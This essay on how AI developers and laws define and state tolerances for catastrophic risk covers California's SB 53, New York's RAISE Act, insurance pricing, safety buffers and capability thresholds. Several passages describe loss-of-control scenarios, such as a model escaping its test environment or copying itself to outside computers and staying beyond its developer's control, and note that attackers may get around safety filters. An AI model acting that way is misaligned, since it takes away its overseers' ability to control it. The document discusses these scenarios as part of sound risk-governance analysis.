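SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

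On severity, the legislature specified that a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. It also excluded information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model that the law regulates. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion by arguing that a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous advice, which prevents one form of the risk creep that marginal comparisons allow.

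The statute describes the required probability only as "foreseeable and material", which it does not define. Suppose a developer's staff put the yearly chance that a model contributes to such an incident at 1 in 1,000. One lawyer might call this material because 50 people could die, while another might call it immaterial because 99.9% of years would pass without the incident. The wording doesn't settle the disagreement. It also doesn't specify a period, and the same risk amounts to about 1% over ten years.

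The developer makes this judgement first. If it decides that a risk is too improbable to be material, the risk is not "catastrophic" in the legal sense, and the duties to assess and reduce catastrophic risk don't apply to it.

The legislature could have set a numerical threshold by replacing "a foreseeable and material risk that" with "more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that", or some other figure. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation does something similar in its draft, which includes a yearly probability for accidents that kill 100 people or more.

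Lawmakers often have good reasons to use words like "material". Courts can work out the meaning case by case, and the law doesn't become obsolete when methods of measurement improve. But courts can only do this if cases reach them, and catastrophes are rare and only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Even when a case is brought, the AI model may be obsolete long before the court rules.

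### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley.

New York and California now require identical frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. New York's law therefore also specifies how severe the harm must be without specifying how likely it must be.

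New York's Act differs from California's law mainly in who applies it. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to carry out the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office could perhaps explain how it interprets "material", which California's attorney general could do only by bringing cases. It probably couldn't require developers to state a probability, because its rules have to implement the Act, which doesn't mention one.

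### Mandatory assessments

In his November 2026 essay on pacing AI development, Dario Amodei proposed federal legislation that would go well beyond transparency requirements. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

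Officials with the power to block training would have to decide how much risk to tolerate. They could set a numerical limit or use another undefined word, but the company that profits from going ahead would no longer make the decision.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because large developers can afford assessments whose cost might ruin a smaller rival. How much it applies would depend on who wrote the standard. If the largest companies defined acceptable risk, they could choose a definition that their own models already met. This would be harder if legislators set a public limit that applied to every developer.

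### Pricing AI disasters

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government require insurers to price hypothetical scenarios for the most severe AI risks, as it has for years with terrorist attacks. Officials might, for example, describe an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts power to several states for a week and ask each insurer how much it would have to pay.

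This would produce better estimates of severity, including losses that spread from one industry to another. But an estimate of what a described attack would cost does not include the probability that it will happen. If the blackout would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and $100 million at 1 in 100. An insurer that sold cover would have to choose between such figures, and would lose money if it chose badly.

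Gabriel Weil, writing in the same magazine as Carpenter, wants to make liability insurance compulsory for this reason, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. The premium would then imply a probability, although insurers would have no better record of past AI catastrophes than developers do. Compulsory insurance also would not limit risk, because a developer that could afford the premium could go ahead at any level of risk an insurer would cover. The largest catastrophes would cost more than any insurer could pay.

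## Whether immature science justifies an unstated tolerance

No law requires developers to say what probability of catastrophe they would accept, and those that don't say usually cite the state of the science. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. The Forum says regulators can set limits on risk in aviation because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little such data, may face kinds of failure nobody has seen before, and can't easily model how people will use their systems. The Forum would give limits on risk a more direct role "if and when robust estimation methods are available".

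It takes several steps to get from there to an unstated tolerance:

1. Developers can't reliably estimate the probability that their models will cause a catastrophe.
2. A risk tolerance is useful only if a developer can reliably tell whether a model is within it.
3. A tolerance would therefore be useless at present.
4. Developers don't have to state something useless.
5. So they may leave their tolerance unstated until the science matures.

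The Forum doesn't go this far. It wants developers to set thresholds of some kind in advance, because otherwise decisions about safeguards "may become more ad hoc". But a developer that cites immature science to justify stating no tolerance needs something like these steps.

### What developers can and can't estimate

There is good evidence that the estimates are unreliable. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that established tests can't provide high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks. They call assessing loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". The paper drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

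The immaturity of the science supports the claim that risk estimates are imprecise, but not that developers know nothing about the risks. A developer that can call a risk "low" can also give a range for it, even if the range is wide.

A risk estimate with a wide range can still settle a decision if the tolerance lies outside that range, so how much the imprecision matters depends on the tolerance. A developer that says the science is too immature to apply a tolerance must therefore have at least a rough one in mind, because otherwise it couldn't know how accurate the science needs to be.

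### A choice about values

The main objection to the argument is that a tolerance is a choice about values, which people can make without measuring anything. People who don't yet know the odds of any particular bet can still decide never to take one with more than a 1% chance of losing their house. If they later can't work out the odds of a complicated bet, they will have trouble applying the rule, but the rule is still clear, and they know what they need to find out.

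SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes a conversation its researchers say they have had many times. One person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak for its models' capabilities, because an attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5%. When asked whether 5% is acceptable, the second person says yes, because the risk of not acting is at least as high. Their disagreement about safeguards is partly a disagreement about how much risk to accept, and better capability tests wouldn't resolve that part.

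Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies already decide implicitly how much risk to accept whenever they release a model. The nuclear industry made that decision openly before it had good estimates. Engineers were proposing numerical limits years before anyone had calculated the full risk of a reactor.

The choice still depends partly on facts, because people accept more risk when they expect to gain more. If AI were about to cure most cancers, many people would tolerate more danger from it. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, think AI's benefits are even harder to measure than its risks, and would leave benefits out of the criteria for now.

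A developer could state a maximum risk that no expected benefit would justify exceeding, even without knowing how large the benefits will be. For example, it could say whether a 1 in 10 chance each year of a million deaths is too much. It may find a 1 in 10,000 chance harder to judge, in which case it could publish a provisional figure and revise it as the benefits become clearer, giving its reasons.

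### Which gaps are scientific

Ziosi and colleagues survey open problems and sort each into one of three types: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or a failure to implement what experts already agree on. This helps separate what researchers don't know from what developers haven't done. The table shows how they classify some of the problems closest to this question.

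| Open problem | Type |
|---|---|
| Building risk models that are comprehensive and capture how risks affect one another | Lack of consensus |
| Combining test results, usage data and incident reports in one risk model | Conflict with established practice |
| Presenting estimates clearly without hiding the uncertainty | Conflict with established practice |
| Defining acceptance criteria that relate to actual harms | Conflict with established practice |
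| Judging whether several risks are acceptable together | Conflict with established practice |
| Applying acceptance criteria consistently across developers | Failure to implement |

Developers who say that comprehensive risk modelling needs more science are right. But Ziosi and colleagues write that the trouble with acceptance criteria is that developers use capabilities as a proxy for risk. They don't attribute problems with either setting or applying the criteria to a lack of consensus.

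The classification doesn't show that setting criteria is easy. "Conflict with established practice" covers cases where developers ignore a standard method that would work, and cases where the method doesn't suit AI. Nobody has a good way to add a risk of mass death to a risk of lost privacy, for example, and finding one may take research. Casper and colleagues also list practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among their research priorities, so they don't attribute the lack of criteria purely to unwillingness.

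SaferAI's grading of twelve companies is another test of how much the science is to blame. If immature science were the main obstacle, companies would score much higher on governance, where they can copy banks and airlines, than on risk analysis. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports median scores of 20% for governance and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, which requires no new science.

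A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Immature science may therefore limit how well the best companies can do, while most fall short for other reasons. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. How strictly SaferAI graded affects the comparison between governance and analysis less than it affects the overall scores.

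Casper and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them. Those incidents were far smaller than the catastrophes in developers' frameworks, so this is only modest evidence about catastrophic risk.

### A limit nobody can check

Defenders of an unstated tolerance can reply that a limit is meaningless, or even misleading, if nobody can check whether a company meets it. If a company announces that it accepts no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, many readers will assume it has shown that its models meet the limit.

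The company can reduce that danger by publishing its range of estimates next to the limit and saying that it hasn't shown compliance. The limit would still be useful because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, an explicit tolerance makes any weakening of standards visible. If a company raised its tolerance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, anyone could see the change without measuring any risk, but outsiders couldn't detect the same change if the company had only promised to keep risk "acceptable".

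Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, go further. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which gives their own views and not the institute's, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and found no process for producing probabilities. They argue that sound risk management requires putting a number on one's uncertainty, even if the number is a guess. A company could write, for instance, that it sees a 5% chance of catastrophe through routes it hasn't anticipated. They say even a guess to the nearest power of ten would help, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different action from a 2% or 0.2% chance.

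A guess about unknown dangers expresses someone's belief and shouldn't be treated as a measurement. But outsiders can learn something from it that they can't learn from "we take these risks seriously." The three authors believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligent AI with today's understanding, and they expect honest estimates to strengthen the case for stopping. Their argument for publishing doesn't depend on that belief, since a company that thinks the risk is tiny has just as much reason to show how it reached that conclusion.

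### An estimate that falls on both sides of the limit

The objection about checking is most serious when the range of risk estimates includes the tolerance. Suppose a developer has a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, and its experts put the risk from a new model somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The tolerance alone doesn't settle whether to release the model, so the developer also needs a rule for what to do when it is unsure whether the risk exceeds the tolerance.

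| Rule | Figure to compare with the limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only if the evidence shows the risk is too high | Low end, 1 in 100,000 | Release |
| Use the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale | About 1 in 3,200 | Stop |
| Use the average, treating each tenfold step as equally likely | About 1 in 690 | Stop |
| Release only if the evidence shows the risk is low enough | High end, 1 in 100 | Stop |

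The rule in the top row lets the developer proceed with a model unless someone proves it too dangerous, so the public bears the uncertainty. The rule in the bottom row makes the developer bear it instead, by holding the model back until someone shows it is safe enough.

The two rules also create opposite incentives. A developer that must show that the high end of the range is below the limit gains from research that narrows the range. If others must instead show that the low end is above the limit, the developer gains from ignorance, because a wider range makes the danger harder to prove. Immature science therefore benefits a company twice if it releases models because nobody has proved them dangerous and states no tolerance because nobody can measure the danger.

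Putting the whole burden on the developer has a drawback too. If the true risk in the example is 1 in 100,000, a developer following the strict rule withholds a model that is well within the limit, perhaps for years, and people lose whatever good it would have done. How to divide the burden is another choice about values, which a developer can announce in advance along with the limit.

A safety buffer is one way to do this. Caputo and colleagues would size the buffer to the likely error in the measurement and require a larger one where the potential harm is worse. In the example, the high end is about 32 times the middle estimate. With a buffer that large, the developer could release the model only if its middle estimate was below about 1 in 316,000. If better methods reduced the possible error to a factor of 3, a middle estimate of 1 in 30,000 would be enough. The tolerance stays at 1 in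 10,000, and the state of the science affects only the size of the buffer.

Older branches of engineering dealt with ignorance similarly. Collman and colleagues note that before engineers had advanced methods for calculating loads, they often gave pressure vessels thicker walls and bridges extra supports. They add that these designs could still fail in unexpected ways, so such a buffer protects better against errors in the estimate than against dangers the estimate leaves out.

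A developer can also release a model to only some users. Robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that Ziosi and colleagues mention, tests each option against many possible futures. Suppose that limiting the model to vetted organisations would cut the risk a hundredfold. The range would then run from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, and the restricted release would meet the limit even at the high end. The developer could choose it without knowing where in the range the true risk lies, although it would have to be confident about the hundredfold cut. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such methods have had little testing on frontier AI.

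### False precision and gaming

Critics of quantifying risk worry that people will trust the numbers too much. Ziosi and colleagues accept that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

The risk of false precision is a good reason to publish estimates as ranges, but it doesn't apply to a tolerance, which is chosen, not measured. Inaccurate speedometers don't make a speed limit of 50 falsely precise, though drivers have to allow for the error.

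Gaming is a more serious problem. Koessler and colleagues recognise that a company with a fixed limit might produce artificially low estimates to stay within it. Suppose an honest estimate is 1 in 8,000, just over a limit of 1 in 10,000. If staff reduce each of three inputs by 10%, which nobody could call unreasonable given the uncertainty, the estimate falls to about 1 in 11,000, which is within the limit.

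Verbal ratings are even easier to game than numbers, because a company that wants to release a model can call its risk "low" without changing any inputs. If the company gives a number, reviewers can ask why the inputs all moved in the direction that favors release. The company could also assign the estimate to someone outside the team that wants the release, and add a buffer so that small adjustments make less difference.

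SaferAI suspects that some developers already make rough estimates in private but don't publish them because numbers seem unserious. If so, outsiders don't benefit from the estimates, while the developers are still exposed to the same biases. Critics might attack published figures, but Collman and colleagues argue that this is largely the point of publishing them, since mistakes in a private estimate may never come to light.

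### Legal exposure

A company's lawyers have a better reason than immature science to avoid stating a numerical risk tolerance. California can fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks, and a violation is easier to prove when the commitment is precise. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

The worry about prosecution is legitimate, but immature science isn't the cause. Better science would increase the risk, because a prosecutor could more easily prove that a model had exceeded its developer's stated limit. A developer that leaves its tolerance unstated for this reason should say so, since research won't remove the legal risk.

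Careful drafting can reduce a company's legal exposure. A company that promises to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 might break that promise without knowing. It could instead promise not to release a model if the high end of its own risk estimate exceeds 1 in 10,000, which is a promise it can keep even if the estimate turns out to be wrong. Collman and colleagues would also accept figures that companies share only in closed sessions with auditors and regulators, provided these people can recognise a bad answer and have the power to stop dangerous work. That would protect a company from some lawsuits but leave the public uninformed. Legislators could do more by requiring a number from every large developer, so that the frank ones are no longer the only ones exposed to lawsuits.

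### Rivals who ignore the limit

A limit that only one company follows may do little good. Anthropic made this argument when it weakened its commitment to pause, and the argument also applies to open models. A reader commenting on *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argued that even if every major company behaved responsibly, people using freely downloadable models could cause the same harms a few years later. In July 2026, Casper and colleagues estimated that the best of those models were 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

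This may be a good argument against promising to stop, depending on how rivals would react, but it is a weak argument against stating a tolerance. A company could say that it considers any risk above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable, that it thinks its own models exceed this, and that it is continuing because it believes stopping would make things worse. Publishing this would be uncomfortable, but it would give governments a much clearer reason to act than saying only that the company's marginal risk is small.

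Numerical limits also let people add up the risk from all developers, which they can't do if each developer promises only that its risk is "acceptable". If five developers each accept a 1 in 10,000 risk a year and the risks are independent, the public faces a risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year. To keep the total to 1 in 10,000, a society would have to hold each of the five to about 1 in 50,000.

Rival companies may even want to cooperate on risk thresholds. Casper and colleagues give carefully defined thresholds as their first example of a shared interest among competitors, and compare it with Boeing and Airbus's cooperation on aviation safety. No company benefits when a competitor's accident turns the public against the whole industry. But a company that expected to win the race by taking more risk might not share that interest, and it would have to let others verify its compliance. Researchers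 are still studying technology, such as special features in computer chips, that could prove compliance without revealing trade secrets.

### Who has the standing to choose

Many people on both sides of this debate agree that companies shouldn't decide alone how much danger the public faces. The Frontier Model Forum thinks setting limits on risk involves difficult trade-offs between values, and calls for a discussion among many parties. Caputo and colleagues would leave the decision to governments and public deliberation. Campos and colleagues want regulators to make the decision through democratic processes.

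Until regulators set a risk tolerance, companies can't avoid choosing their own. Doubts about whether they have the standing to choose are a reason to publish the tolerance, so that people with more standing can object to it. Campos and colleagues recommend that companies set a tolerance until regulators do, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

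Companies also shouldn't simply borrow the methods they use for business risks. One standard technique, which Ziosi and colleagues describe, sets the limit at the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability. That makes sense for a company's investments. But the harm a catastrophe does to other people could be many times larger than everything the company has to lose, so a limit based on the company's survival would be far too loose.

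The best remaining argument for silence is that the first published number might become the standard. If a leading company announced a risk tolerance of 1 in 1,000, legislators with no figure of their own might adopt it, and the industry would in effect have written its own rule. A company could make this less likely by publishing its reasoning and the alternatives it rejected. Even if nobody publishes a number, industry practice is likely to influence legislators, and they would find it harder to see what that practice was.

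### Setting capability thresholds from a limit on risk

Several proposals would let a developer use a tolerance without relying on a new risk estimate for every release. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define limits on risk, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. In their example of a limit, a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

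Suppose a developer won't let a model raise the yearly chance of a certain biological attack by more than 1 percentage point (the numbers in this example are invented). Its experts expect two serious attempts a year, so the model can raise each attempt's chance of success by at most about half a point. They think 5% of attackers with a workable plan would carry it out without being stopped, so the model can raise the chance of a workable plan by at most about 10 points, say from 10% to 20%. The experts set the capability threshold at the test score where they would expect a rise of that size.

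Staff can check each new model against the threshold within days. The difficult estimates remain, but people can argue about them when the developer sets the threshold, before the company has a finished model it is eager to sell. Outsiders can also see what the threshold is for. If the police learned that there were really 20 attempts a year, the same limit would allow the chance of a workable plan to rise by only about 1 percentage point, and the developer would have to lower the threshold.

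This approach still depends on a risk model that could be badly wrong, and a threshold can seem reassuring long after its assumptions have stopped being true. Koessler and colleagues would give risk limits a more direct role if risk estimates become more reliable, and they consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set those limits.

### Matching safeguards to capabilities

A developer can't determine from a capability threshold alone how strong its safeguards need to be. Campos and colleagues therefore pair a key risk indicator, such as a test score, with a key control indicator, such as the share of attacks that a filter blocks. The first is a proxy for the danger, and the second is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards. When a model reaches a certain level on the first, the safeguards must reach a certain level on the second.

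In the same example, suppose a model without safeguards would raise an attacker's chance of a workable plan by 50 percentage points. To keep the average rise to 10 points, the safeguards must deny help to at least 80% of attackers. For a stronger model that would add 80 points, they must deny help to at least 87.5%. If the developer's safeguards can deny help to at most 85%, it may go ahead with the weaker model but must put the stronger one on hold.

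Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which task an AI model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Results on a test built from such tasks would then indicate risk outside the laboratory. They also note that developers currently have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so developers may have to hold back capabilities to stay within the limit. The approach is weakest where the control indicator is unreliable. A filter that stops 87.5% of testers might stop a far smaller share of attackers who have months to find a way around it.

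### Tiers and described scenarios

Caputo and colleagues at Oxford propose sorting AI systems into tiers of expected harm, each with safeguards decided in advance. Developers would define the tiers with numbers for dangers whose probability and severity they can estimate. Where the estimates would be too uncertain, they would describe scenarios instead, and they would use capabilities only if scenarios didn't work either.

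They think cyberattacks are a good place to start quantifying risk. Smaller attacks will probably come before the largest ones, and existing systems for reporting them would help researchers correct their estimates. Loss of control is harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary widely in severity. In a tier based on scenarios, the top level would be the whole disaster and lower levels would be partial versions of it, such as a model that escapes its test environment but can't keep itself running.

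The flexibility to use different methods for different risks keeps developers from using one immeasurable risk as an excuse to measure none. It also lets them declare every inconvenient risk too uncertain to quantify. Caputo and colleagues say that someone still needs to work out criteria for choosing between the methods. Until then, a developer could at least explain why it moved a particular risk from one method to another.

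For loss of control, a developer could also set a limit on the probability of a scenario described in words, as Campos and colleagues suggest. For example, it might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that one of its models copies itself to outside computers and stays beyond the company's control for a week. This would make clear what the limit covers without requiring anyone to estimate how many people such a model might kill.

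A precise scenario leaves out everything that doesn't match it, such as a model that does its damage in six days. If the developer adds more scenarios, their limits add up, so ten scenarios limited to 1 in 10,000 each would allow a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. The developer would also need an overall limit, with part of it set aside for dangers nobody has described.
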